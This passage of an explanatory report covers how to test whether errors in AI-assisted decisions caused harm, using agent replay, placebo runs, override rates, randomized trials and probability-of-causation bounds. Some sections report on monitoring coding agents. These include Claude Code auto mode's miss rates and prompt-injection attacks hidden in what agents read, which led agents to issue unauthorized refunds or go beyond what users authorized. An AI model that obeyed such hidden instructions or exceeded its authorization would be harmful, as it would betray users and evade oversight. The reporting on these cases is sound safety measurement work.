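Five runs leave a lot of uncertainty about a single case. Using 95% Wilson intervals, a standard method for estimating proportions from small samples, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 100% after five successes out of five, and from about 4% to 62% after one out of five. The matching interval for the difference is about 19 to 96 percentage points, so the new email very probably helped, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

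The size of the effect can matter in law, because a legal test may require a certain chance that the decision would have been different. Causal repair leaves out ordinary variation between runs, so it can be compared with that required chance. If a test required a different result to be more likely than not, an effect of 19 points would fall short and an effect of 96 points would easily pass.

We can also gauge the uncertainty by counting the possible splits. If the new email had made no difference, six successes among ten runs would split five to one in its favour about one time in 42. If the changed refund had made no difference, all three successes would fall in the placebo group about one time in 12, so the counts alone are weaker evidence that the refund did harm than that the email helped. We can be more confident about the refund because we also know that the check rejects any refund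 that is wrong by even a cent.

Nine models proposed a new email at step 43, and 43 of the 45 runs that followed succeeded. This leaves little doubt that a better email usually works, even though the nine versions weren't identical. The placebo rate is still uncertain because all nine proposals share the same five placebo runs. Fifty placebo runs with the same 20% success rate would have narrowed the range to between 11% and 33%.

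Five runs are enough for Canale and Soulis' main purpose, comparing models over many cases. They calculated that using only one run of each kind would have changed a model's average score by a mean of 3.2 points. An agency that wants to know what happened to one claimant can't average over other cases, so it needs more runs of her case.

### Why restarting early also changes later steps

An investigator without a correction to test may only want to know which step mattered. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a method for this called resampling. The investigator returns to a step, has the same model decide again under the same conditions, and continues the run from there. If the result often changes, it was sensitive to something that happened at that step or later.

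The difficulty is that re-running a case from an early step also repeats every later decision. Suppose an AI agent at the benefits agency opens a claimant's documents, chooses which of two payslips to use, and writes the letter. The order in which it opens the documents makes no difference. It chooses the wrong payslip half the time, as it did in the recorded run, and that choice determines what the letter says.

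- Resampling the letter never rescues the run, because the wrong payslip is already fixed.
- Resampling the choice of payslip rescues the run half the time.
- Resampling the opening of the documents also rescues it half the time, because the agent then has to choose a payslip again.

The first step looks as important as the second, although it had no influence on the decision. Shah handles this with a point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval excluding zero. In the example, that step is the choice of payslip, after which deciding again at a later step no longer helps.

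In Shah's example, a customer service agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund is the harmful action, but it carries out the decision made one step earlier, and the rule is designed to identify that decision.

Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest step that meets their definition, while Shah chooses the latest. The difference makes sense because Zhang and colleagues correct a mistake, whereas Shah's resampling only gives the agent another chance, and an early step usually offers more chances than a late one.

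A placebo replay handles the same problem differently. If the investigator replaced the first step with a different order of documents, the corrected run and the placebo would both succeed about half the time, because the agent chooses a payslip again in each. The difference between them would be close to zero, as it should be. Shah's method instead compares the new runs with the recorded one, so it needs a separate rule to exclude the early steps.

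The point-of-commitment rule depends on having enough runs. If deciding again at a late step would rescue 20% of runs, five runs would still all fail about one time in three, and the rule would then wrongly point to an earlier step. Looking at one step at a time can also mislead if two mistakes cause a failure only together. For these cases, Shah uses Shapley values, which divide responsibility among several steps.

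Shah tested the method on small artificial models with a known cause, and it found the right step. Real systems are harder to replay because language models that run on a provider's servers can give different answers even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Shah therefore reports how often a replayed action matches the recorded one. An agency should check this too, because if the steps it meant to leave alone come out differently, it is no longer re-running the claimant's case.

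### How often one correction is enough

Canale and Soulis selected 62 failures that were stable enough to test. In each, the worker had failed at least two of three new attempts at the same task. When they replayed the worker's own action at its first irreversible step, it went on to succeed in no more than one run in five. They then asked 13 models to diagnose each failure.

xAI's Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair score, at +51.3 points (95% interval +40 to +63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the scores don't give a reliable ranking. The comparison was also uneven because Anthropic's Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 15.2 points at its highest setting.

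The placebo made a large difference to these scores. As a baseline, the researchers chose steps at random and repeated the worker's original action. This corrected nothing, yet 27.7% of the runs then succeeded. Many of the random steps probably came early in the run, when the worker still had most of its decisions to make. The causal repair for this baseline was −0.6 points, as one would expect from doing nothing. A study that reported only the success rate after a correction could present this baseline as a method that fixes more than a quarter of failures.

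Some failures were much easier to repair than others. Corrections scored an average of +73.5 in the 12 runs with both a missing refund and a missing or incomplete email, but +13.4 in the 13 runs with three or more kinds of error. For five of the failures, no model made a successful repair in any run. Some failures combine independent mistakes that one action cannot fix.

Causal repair was also larger on average when the worker had not looked at the evidence. In 33 of the cases, part of the information was in images, such as a photographed form with a handwritten correction. The average causal repair was +50.2 in the 17 cases where the worker never opened an attachment, and +27.6 where the worker had looked at the images and still failed. Often it was enough to make the worker open the image, and two diagnosing models that could not process images did fairly well on these cases. For the same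 reason, a skipped review may be easier to correct than a poor one, at least if the file contains clear evidence of the mistake.

A successful correction does not show where the failure began. If the worker skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40, an investigator might repair the run at either step. Agreeing with other models about which step is important does not guarantee a good correction either. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose the step favoured by the other models in 87% of cases, more often than any other model, but ranked eighth for causal repair.

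Diagnoses of individual cases were also unstable. When the researchers asked another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, to diagnose all 62 failures again, it chose the same step in 74% of them. Its total score barely changed, but its scores for individual cases moved by 21 points on average. An agency that relies on a model to find the error in one claim should therefore run the diagnosis more than once.

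These results come from small worker models in one simulated office, and a single worker produced 41 of the 62 failures. When Canale and Soulis tried a stronger worker on 210 attempts, they found only three repeated failures. Those three cases succeeded in 60% to 80% of replays even with nothing corrected, so none could be used.

The selection also excludes one-off mistakes, such as overlooking a payslip that the agent would normally notice. To measure how much such a mistake mattered, we have to start the placebo replay at the mistake and keep it in place. If the replay starts earlier, the agent will usually avoid the mistake the second time. The placebo will then succeed often, and the mistake will seem to have mattered much less than it did.

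### Preventing a failure and explaining it afterwards

The models in the first test were told that the run had failed. A reviewer usually has to decide without this information, so Canale and Soulis also tested five models as live supervisors. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, the model received the run so far and could either allow the action or replace it, but it could replace only one action per run. The researchers mixed the 62 failures with 25 runs that would have succeeded, and did not tell the models which were which.

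Four of the models had also taken part in the first test. On the same runs, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored +30.6 at preventing failures live and +45.2 at explaining them afterwards, a gap of 14.5 points (95% interval 5 to 23). The other three showed no statistically clear difference, so the gap may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol.

In 40% of the runs, GPT-6.1 Sol intervened too early, before the step it named as decisive when it saw the full record. In the failing runs, 81% of its interventions made the worker read a document, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. The worker could read the document and still make the same mistake later.

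An agency should be cautious when it decides what a proper review would have found. An investigator who knows that a decision was wrong can immediately pick out the document that shows this, but a competent reviewer who saw only the draft and the file might have missed it. For the but-for test, the corrected review should use only the information that was available at the time.

The supervisors' false alarms did almost no damage. The supervisors intervened in one to eight of the 25 runs that would have succeeded without help, but the worker usually completed the task anyway. Unnecessary interventions could do more harm in another process.

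### Failures without a decisive step

Replay can also fail to find any decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) used simulated customer service for an airline and a retailer to compare methods for finding the decisive step with a rule that always picks the last step. On three sets of failures, this rule agreed with the labels 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. It did better than the other methods tested on those sets, including one that asked a language model to read the whole run.

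The rule did so well because of how the researchers had labelled the failures. They defined "decisive" more narrowly than Zhang and colleagues did. Their decisive step is the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions can no longer produce the right final state, such as cancelling a ticket that the airline can't reinstate. Replay could verify such a step in only 66 (11.1%) of 596 failures by one small model.

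Most of the others were omissions, in which the agent stopped before the task was done. In one run, the agent looked up a customer's details and passed the case to a human without making the change the customer needed. No step it had taken made the right result impossible. The researchers still needed a label for these runs, so they used the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. On failures with a verified step, the last-step rule's accuracy fell to near chance.

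The share depends on the agent and on how many of its actions are hard to reverse, so the 11.1% is not a general rate. In the same study, the share was 36.4% for the airline tasks and 2.3% for the retail tasks. For a different model on a set of telecoms tasks, it was 87.4%.

Errors may also have mattered in the other 530 failures. An omission can be a but-for cause, and a replay can test this by adding the missing action. In Canale and Soulis' experiment, the models chose the final step on their own 117 times, typically to add a single missing action before the worker finished, and about 90% of those runs then succeeded. But the last step is a poor choice for failures in general. When the researchers forced GPT-6.1 Sol to choose it in every case, the model's score dropped from +45.2 to +28.1.

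An omission often can't be tied to a single moment. A reviewer who never asks for a missing payslip could have asked at any time before she approved the draft, so any moment chosen as the time of the error would be arbitrary. An agency can instead ask what she should have done and by when.

### Whether a correction creates new harm

Checking only the final result of a replay can miss harm along the way. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, tested medical AI systems on 300 cases from a Chinese hospital, a US hospital database and a collection of teaching cases. The systems received the evidence in stages and had to recommend tests and treatment at each stage. In the Chinese hospital cases, 55.2% of the runs that reached an acceptable final diagnosis included an earlier decision with moderate or severe potential harm.

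The researchers then continued each run from its first serious error in four ways: with no feedback, with an instruction to reconsider, with a structured correction, or with the same correction in ordinary prose. The structured correction stated the problem, the right action and the reasons for it. Clinicians assessed the continuations of 150 errors without knowing which feedback the system had received.

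| Result | After an instruction to reconsider | After a structured correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original error resolved at the next decision | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Error resolved, with a defensible next decision and no potentially unsafe element | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| New, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem within two decisions | 19.7% | 30.2% |

The detailed correction fixed far more errors, but new problems also followed it more often, by 10.5 percentage points (95% interval 1.9 to 19.1). Only 39.6% of the errors given a structured correction ended in a safe recovery, with the error resolved and no new unsafe problem within two decisions. The wording of the correction made little difference, since the prose version resolved 72.6% of errors.

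The corrections were rarely at fault. Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems kept following a correction after newer evidence had made it out of date. Claims that the current evidence did not support made up 21.0% of the new problems after a structured correction, compared with 13.0% after an instruction to reconsider. Similarly, an AI system at the benefits agency that has been corrected to use the March payslip may keep using it after the April payslip arrives.

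These figures do not show how many of the new problems the corrections caused, which would require a comparison with the runs that received no feedback. An instruction to reconsider can also change what a system does next. The clinicians judged potential harm rather than injuries to real patients, and such judgements vary. In a separate pilot, ten clinical annotators rated the same 50 errors and agreed only slightly better than chance on which ones carried moderate or severe potential harm.

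New errors in a replay also complicate the but-for test. If a replay corrects a claimant's salary and the claim still fails, the salary error may not have affected the decision, or a new error may have occurred in the replay. The agency has to read the replays in which the claim still failed to find out which.

The medical replays were also limited because they used records of past care. If an AI system recommended a test that the patient never had, there was no result to return. Old claim files have the same limit, whereas a simulated office can respond to new actions. If the reviewer never asked for a missing payslip, the agency can replay the request, but it would have to get the payslip from the claimant.

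## Measuring how often reviewers change decisions across many cases

Replaying a case does not work with a human reviewer, because she remembers the file and her own verdict. Giving her new files helps only partly, because she gains practice as she goes. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants picked job candidates once without AI and then in further rounds with simulated AI suggestions. Any change in their choices between the first round and the later ones could partly reflect practice.

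Researchers compare the results of large groups of cases. If two groups are alike except for the review they received, the difference in their results is the effect of the review. This effect is a rate for the group, and applying it to one person's case takes a separate calculation.

### What an override rate leaves open

Most organisations can easily count their override rate, the share of proposals that a reviewer changes. The rate mixes three quantities. If w is the share of proposals that are wrong, c the share of wrong proposals she changes, and f the share of correct proposals she changes, then:

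override rate = w × c + (1 − w) × f

In the claims example, 51% of the 940 flagged drafts are wrong. The reviewer changes 75% of the wrong drafts and 5% of the correct ones, so her override rate is 41%.

In practice, an agency usually sees only its total override rate. Two agencies could both have a rate of 3% and send out very different numbers of wrong decisions. At one, 3% of the drafts are wrong and the reviewer corrects all of them, so no wrong decisions go out. At the other, 30% are wrong and the reviewer corrects one in ten, so 27 of every 100 claims get a wrong decision.

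Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks users to approve many of its actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of Claude's plans. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people approve requests without reading them, though it accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Plans may also deserve rejection more often, so the difference between the two rates doesn't show that users are approving actions carelessly.

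An organisation that wants to know which explanation is right has four main designs to choose from.

| Design | What the organisation does | What it can measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Places known errors among real cases | How often reviewers catch errors of that kind | How common real errors are, and whether they are as easy to spot |
| Random assignment | Lets chance decide which cases get which review | The average effect of the review on decisions | Which individual decisions changed |
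| Blind second review | Has another person decide the same case without seeing the first verdict | How often another reviewer would decide differently | Which of the two is right |
| Natural experiment | Studies an accident or rule that altered the review of some cases | The effect of a fault under real working conditions | Whether the affected cases also differed in other ways |

### Seeded errors

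To find out whether people read the requests they approve, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%.

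The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Habit is the obvious explanation, but testers who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start.

The study makes it hard to attribute the 97% approval rate to safe commands alone, but its figures may not hold for ordinary users. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a careless approval could not damage their own projects. Anthropic also published the results to support a product change that replaces users' approvals with an automated check.

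The benefits agency could seed errors too, for example by placing copies of old claims with a wrong salary in the reviewer's queue. It would have to withdraw these drafts before any letter went out. It should also seed correct drafts that the checker appears to have flagged, since a reviewer who changed every draft would catch all the seeded errors and still do a lot of harm.

The seeded errors need to resemble real ones. If the agency copies only mistakes that someone has already found, it will overestimate how often the reviewer catches subtle ones. The agency also needs enough seeded errors to estimate the catch rate precisely. A reviewer who catches 15 out of 20 has a catch rate of 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 89%.

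### Miss and false-alarm rates of an automated approver

Auto mode, Claude Code's automated check, blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 commands that Anthropic had shown the testers. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed only 6 that they had blocked. Its block rate did not fall in longer sessions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of auto mode, in which simple actions such as reading files went ahead without a check. For riskier actions, a language model first gave a quick yes-or-no answer and tended towards blocking. If it flagged the action, the model reasoned through the same evidence more carefully and made the final decision. The model saw the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations could not lead it to approve an action.

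| What Anthropic tested | Number of actions | Quick answer only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on employees' ordinary actions | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on artificial attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed most of the false alarms but also allowed some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a user who asks an agent to clean up a code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the change's history.

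The 17% is the most relevant of these figures and the least certain. With 52 actions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out any that nobody noticed. Rates also depend heavily on the test set. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a separate test in which auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked.

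A false alarm here rarely changes the final result, because the agent is told why the action was refused and usually finds another way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system prompts the user. Being able to recover matters because false alarms could easily outnumber correct blocks. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, 10,000 actions would produce about 8 correct blocks and 40 false alarms.

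The number of bad results a check prevents depends on how often the agent goes wrong without it, as well as on the check's miss rate. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, attackers hid malicious instructions in material that coding agents read. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded when the model had full access, and 5.83% succeeded when an automated reviewer checked its actions. The reviewer therefore prevented about 13 of every 100 attempted attacks from succeeding. Against Anthropic's latest models, 0.09% of attacks succeeded without a check and none succeeded with auto mode, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer, which may perform differently.

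### Random assignment

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and those who approve actions manually may work on different projects or give different instructions. Assigning cases to groups at random removes this problem.

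A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, did this with real court hearings. Shortly after an arrest, a judge decides whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signed promise to return. A risk score called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to predict whether the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and a fixed formula turns the predictions into a recommendation. The judge received the score and recommendation in a random selection of cases. The following percentages come from counts published in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

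| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision differed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Cash bail when the formula recommended release | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail when the formula recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

When judges saw the recommendation, their decisions matched it in 75.5% of cases, but about 70% would have matched without it. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), so the 75.5% figure alone would overstate its influence. The overall use of cash bail hardly changed, because extra bail in some cases offset extra releases in others.

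Telling whether the decisions improved is harder, because if a judge requires cash bail, nobody can observe how the person would have behaved after an unconditional release. Ben-Michael and colleagues solve this by comparing the group whose judges saw recommendations with the group whose judges did not. Suppose each group contains 1,000 people, and an unknown number G in each would have behaved well if released. Without recommendations, judges release 700 people who behave well and 60 who reoffend. They therefore make 60 wrong releases and require bail unnecessarily from G − 700 people, for a total of G − 640 errors. With recommendations, they release 710 who behave well and 55 who reoffend, for a total of G − 655 errors. The second total is smaller by 15, whatever G is. The method works only because random assignment makes G about the same in both groups.

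In the real trial, the recommendations made no significant difference to the error rate. Following the formula in every case would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judges imposed. These results come from interim data in one county and an older kind of risk score, but they are not unusual. Dyevre's review of research on AI in courts, *Man and Machine* (2026), concluded that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

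The Dane County trial varied the AI's advice but not the human review. An agency that wants to measure the effect of skipped or hurried review has to vary the review, for instance by randomly giving reviewers five minutes for some files and 20 for others.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues), tested whether people correct an AI system's discrimination. In 2023, the researchers recruited 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The first group had no AI, the second had a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the third had a "generic" system that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned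 the third group that relying on its system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both systems equally often, but not very often. Even when the system rated one applicant two grades higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The advice still affected the results. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the generic one they discriminated against women.

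So a high override rate does not guarantee that the AI's errors stay out of the final decisions. These professionals departed from the advice very often, but it influenced their remaining choices enough to change the overall pattern. The experiment involved small payments and applicants who had done sums or played a money game, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a real bank.

Some trials can follow people long enough to count the errors that reviewers missed. HealthDay (2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported breast screening or the usual reading by two people. The main measure was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening but before the next one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). A large increase in missed cancers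 is therefore unlikely, but the trial does not prove a reduction. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. MASAI therefore compared two whole screening processes, so it cannot show how a radiologist responds when the AI flags the wrong spot. England has since begun a larger trial, with nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026)).

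### Blind second review

A blind second review comes closest to asking the same reviewer again. The organisation takes a random sample of finished cases, hides the first verdict and gives each file to another person. If the organisation also hides the AI's proposal, it can see what someone would have decided without being influenced by the proposal.

Careful reviewers also disagree with each other, so the comparison needs a baseline, similar to a placebo replay. Suppose the agency takes 200 files that its staff reviewed in a hurry and has two careful reviewers decide each one separately. If the hurried verdict differs from a careful one in 15% of files, while the careful reviewers differ from each other in 10%, only the extra five percentage points suggest a problem with the hurried review. This rough measure can miss harm in borderline cases, where careful reviewers already split evenly,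 and it cannot detect mistakes that everyone makes.

Two breast screening studies used blinding to isolate the effect of AI. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, which covers the GEMINI study, human readers made their usual decision without seeing the AI's result. If they decided not to call a woman back but the AI recommended it, two or three senior readers reviewed her images with the AI's markings. The hospital therefore knows which women it called back because of the AI. But since the AI could only add recalls, the design provides little evidence on whether it could prevent unnecessary ones. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists also read the images blind and saw the AI's results only at a later meeting.

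*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used old mammograms to study how people settle disagreements between readers, a step called arbitration. It used follow-up records for 45,602 women from two English screening centres. In one version of the process, the original two human readers judged each case, and in the other, a Google system replaced the second reader. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the cases that each version sent to them. Both versions used the same women, so the comparison avoids the differences between patients that a trial has to balance by randomly assigning them to groups.

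In the version with AI, arbitration raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%, preventing about 3,900 unnecessary recalls. But the arbitrators also overruled the AI in 93 women who had cancer or developed it later. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 appeared before the next screening (interval cancers), and 52 were found at the next screening. Before arbitration, a reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of all women with interval cancers, but only 8.8% were still due for recall afterwards.

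Not all 93 decisions by the arbitrators were poor. The location of the cancer was known for 84 of the women, and for 36 of these the AI had marked the wrong place. A careful reader who looked there and saw nothing suspicious had good reason to overrule the AI. For another 24, the AI had marked only the cancer, so these decisions are more likely to be errors that changed the result. Even in these cases, a recall might not have led to a diagnosis, especially when the cancer did not appear until three years later.

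### Natural experiments

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies how child-welfare workers responded when a technical fault gave them false scores, which no agency could ethically do as an experiment. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a tool that scores calls to its child abuse hotline from 1 to 20. Workers use the score, the call and the county's records to decide whether to investigate. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the screen shows a "mandatory" label, and a worker can decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

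For some time the tool read certain nonzero records as zero, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. The researchers recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions on 11,802 calls. Workers chose to investigate 66% of the calls labelled mandatory, but 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

Workers did even better when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They investigated calls that should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score the screen showed, so the fault seems to have had little effect on those decisions.

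The false label does not account for all of the 57%. Workers investigated about 45% of calls overall, and they would have investigated many of the wrongly labelled ones anyway. Measuring the label's effect requires knowing how often they investigated similar calls that correctly lacked it.

The recalculated score can also be wrong about a family, but later events partly support the workers' judgement. Social workers who investigated calls scored between 11 and 15 offered services to more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

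Reading a record as zero matters only if the family has a record, so families with longer histories were probably more exposed to the fault. The workers could also open the original records, and many had learned the job before the tool existed, advantages that other reviewers may lack. De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt whether later recruits would do as well. The data end in 2017, and the tool displayed only a number. Reviewers might find it harder to contradict a modern system that writes a fluent explanation.

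Reviewers may also correct errors in one direction more than the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of mistakes in Maryland's sentencing recommendations. Judges in that study tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh but were more likely to accept ones that were too lenient for violent offences.

### From a group rate to one person's case

Suppose the benefits agency randomly assigns claims to flawed or sound review, and finds that flawed review leads to wrong refusals in 12% of cases and sound review in 8%. One claimant had a flawed review and was wrongly refused. The probability that sound review would have spared her is called the probability of necessity:

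PN = Pr(no wrong refusal under sound review | flawed review and a wrong refusal)

The trial cannot measure this directly because no claimant received both kinds of review. But Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper first published in 2000, derived the tightest limits that such data allow. If p₁ is the rate of wrong refusals under flawed review and p₀ the rate under sound review, then:

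max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

With p₁ = 0.12 and p₀ = 0.08, the lower limit is 0.04 / 0.12, or one third. The upper limit is 0.12 / 0.12, or one.

Out of 1,000 claimants, flawed review would wrongly refuse 120 and sound review would wrongly refuse 80. The range is so wide because the trial does not show how many claimants are in both groups.

| Wrongly refused under both reviews | Only under flawed review | Only under sound review | Probability of necessity |
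|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 0 | 40/120 = 33% |
| 60 | 60 | 20 | 60/120 = 50% |
| 50 | 70 | 30 | 70/120 = 58% |
| 0 | 120 | 80 | 120/120 = 100% |

Every row produces the same 12% and 8%, so a larger trial would not show which row is correct. In the top row, the flaw never spares anyone a wrong refusal. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity, and under it the probability is exactly one third. If the flaw spares h people in 1,000, the probability is (40 + h) / 120.

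A flaw in review can protect some people from errors, because a reviewer who doesn't open a file can't wrongly change a correct draft. In the original claims example, the reviewer correctly changed 360 of the flagged drafts and wrongly changed 23. If she had approved all 940 without reading them, 480 decisions would have been wrong instead of 143. Tian and Pearl's lower limit on the share of those 480 errors that her review corrected is 337/480, or 70%. The true share is 360/480, or 75%. The two differ because of the 23 claimants whose correct drafts would have stood if she had skipped the review.

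### Why the range may not settle a legal test

If a legal test requires that a different result was more likely than not, we cannot tell from the 12% and 8% whether a claimant meets it, because the range from one third to one includes one half. The claimant meets it only if the flaw would have spared more than 20 people in 1,000, and the trial provides no information about that number. A test that requires only a realistic possibility is much easier to meet, since even the lower limit of one third should satisfy it.

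As a shortcut, courts have often used relative risk, the rate with the error divided by the rate without it. A relative risk above 2 implies that the probability of necessity is above one half, provided that nothing else distinguishes the groups. The relative risk in this example is 1.5, but *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) points out that a value below 2 does not show that the probability is below one half, only that we can't be sure it is above. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) adds more generally that scientific evidence can at best provide an interval for this probability.

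Sampling error adds uncertainty. If the agency had tested 1,000 claims in each group, the lower limit of one third would have a 95% interval of about 13% to 49%.

More information about the claimant can narrow the range. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derived tighter limits from measured characteristics of the people in a study, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) does so from partial knowledge of how the causes are connected. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 claims contain handwritten evidence, and flawed review wrongly refuses 40% of these while sound review wrongly refuses 10%. For the other 800, the rates are 5% and 7.5%. The totals are still 120 and 80, but the lower limit for a claimant with handwritten evidence is now 75%, enough to show that the flaw probably mattered. For the other claimants, the lower limit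 falls to zero.

The calculation also has to change if the agency did not assign flawed reviews at random. Suppose that in ordinary work 500 claims get flawed review, with 70 wrong refusals, and 500 get sound review, with 30. The relative risk is 2.3, so the shortcut gives a probability of at least 57%. But tired reviewers may get the difficult files at the end of the day. If a trial shows that sound review of all 1,000 claims would produce 80 wrong refusals, then 50 of those must come from the 500 claims that got flawed review, since the other 500 produced 30. Flawed review therefore added 20 wrong refusals to the first group's total, and the lower limit is 20/70, or 29%.

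To get a more precise figure than a range, the agency needs to see the results for the same file with and without the flaw. It can get both from an automated reviewer by replay. For human review, it can give copies of the same files to different reviewers, some working under the flawed conditions and some under sound ones. This would give an estimate of how many wrong refusals the flaw prevents, although some of the differences in results would come from the reviewers themselves.

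## Judging several errors at once

To replay a case or estimate a probability of necessity, an investigator removes one error and leaves the rest unchanged. This can mislead her when there are several errors, because the effect of correcting one may depend on whether the others are still there.

### Two cases in which correcting one error misleads

Suppose an agency is about to overpay a claimant. Two automated checkers screen the payment and either could stop it, but both miss the mistake. In another case, a valid claim needs approval from two reviewers who decide separately, and both wrongly refuse it.

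| Errors corrected | Overpayment | Refused claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agency pays too much | Refused |
| Only the first | Agency stops the payment | Refused |
| Only the second | Agency stops the payment | Refused |
| Both | Agency stops the payment | Granted |

If the investigator corrects one error at a time, each checker's miss looks fully responsible for the overpayment, so the two misses seem to account for 200% of it. With the refused claim, each refusal looks harmless, although the claim failed only because of both refusals together.

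The but-for test correctly shows what correcting each error alone would have changed. The investigator goes wrong if she adds these answers up, or if she concludes that two errors with no effect of their own had no effect together. Each reviewer could truthfully say that the claim would have been refused even without her mistake. If the agency accepted both defences, it would leave a valid claim refused and find nobody at fault. The refusal is overdetermined, meaning that more than one cause was enough to produce it.

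### Correcting the errors as a group

The simplest remedy is to correct every known error at once. If the result is still wrong, the investigator has probably overlooked something. If it is now right, she can correct smaller groups of errors to find out which ones mattered. For the overpayment, correcting either miss is enough. For the refused claim, she has to correct both refusals. Correcting a misspelt street name along with them would also give the right result, so she should look for the smallest groups that work.

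The number of possible groups grows quickly, from 3 for two errors to 31 for five and 1,023 for ten. With ten errors, replaying an automated process five times for each group would take more than 5,000 runs. The investigator can reduce this number by first excluding errors that had no path to the final decision.

Looking for a single decisive error does not solve the problem. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition of a decisive error to failures that no single correction can repair. Under its extension, the decisive error is the step whose correction reduces the failure most. In the refused claim, correcting either refusal alone does not reduce the failure, so the two steps tie at zero.

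Correcting all the errors together is usually enough for the claimant, who wants to know whether a sound process would have granted her claim. It does not show how each error contributed to the decision, which the agency may need to know before it retrains a reviewer or repairs a checker.

### Necessary parts of a sufficient set

Under the NESS test, an error is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set, a group of actual conditions that together were enough for the result. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* traces the name to a 1985 article by the legal scholar Richard Wright, who built on work by Hart and Honoré and by Mackie.

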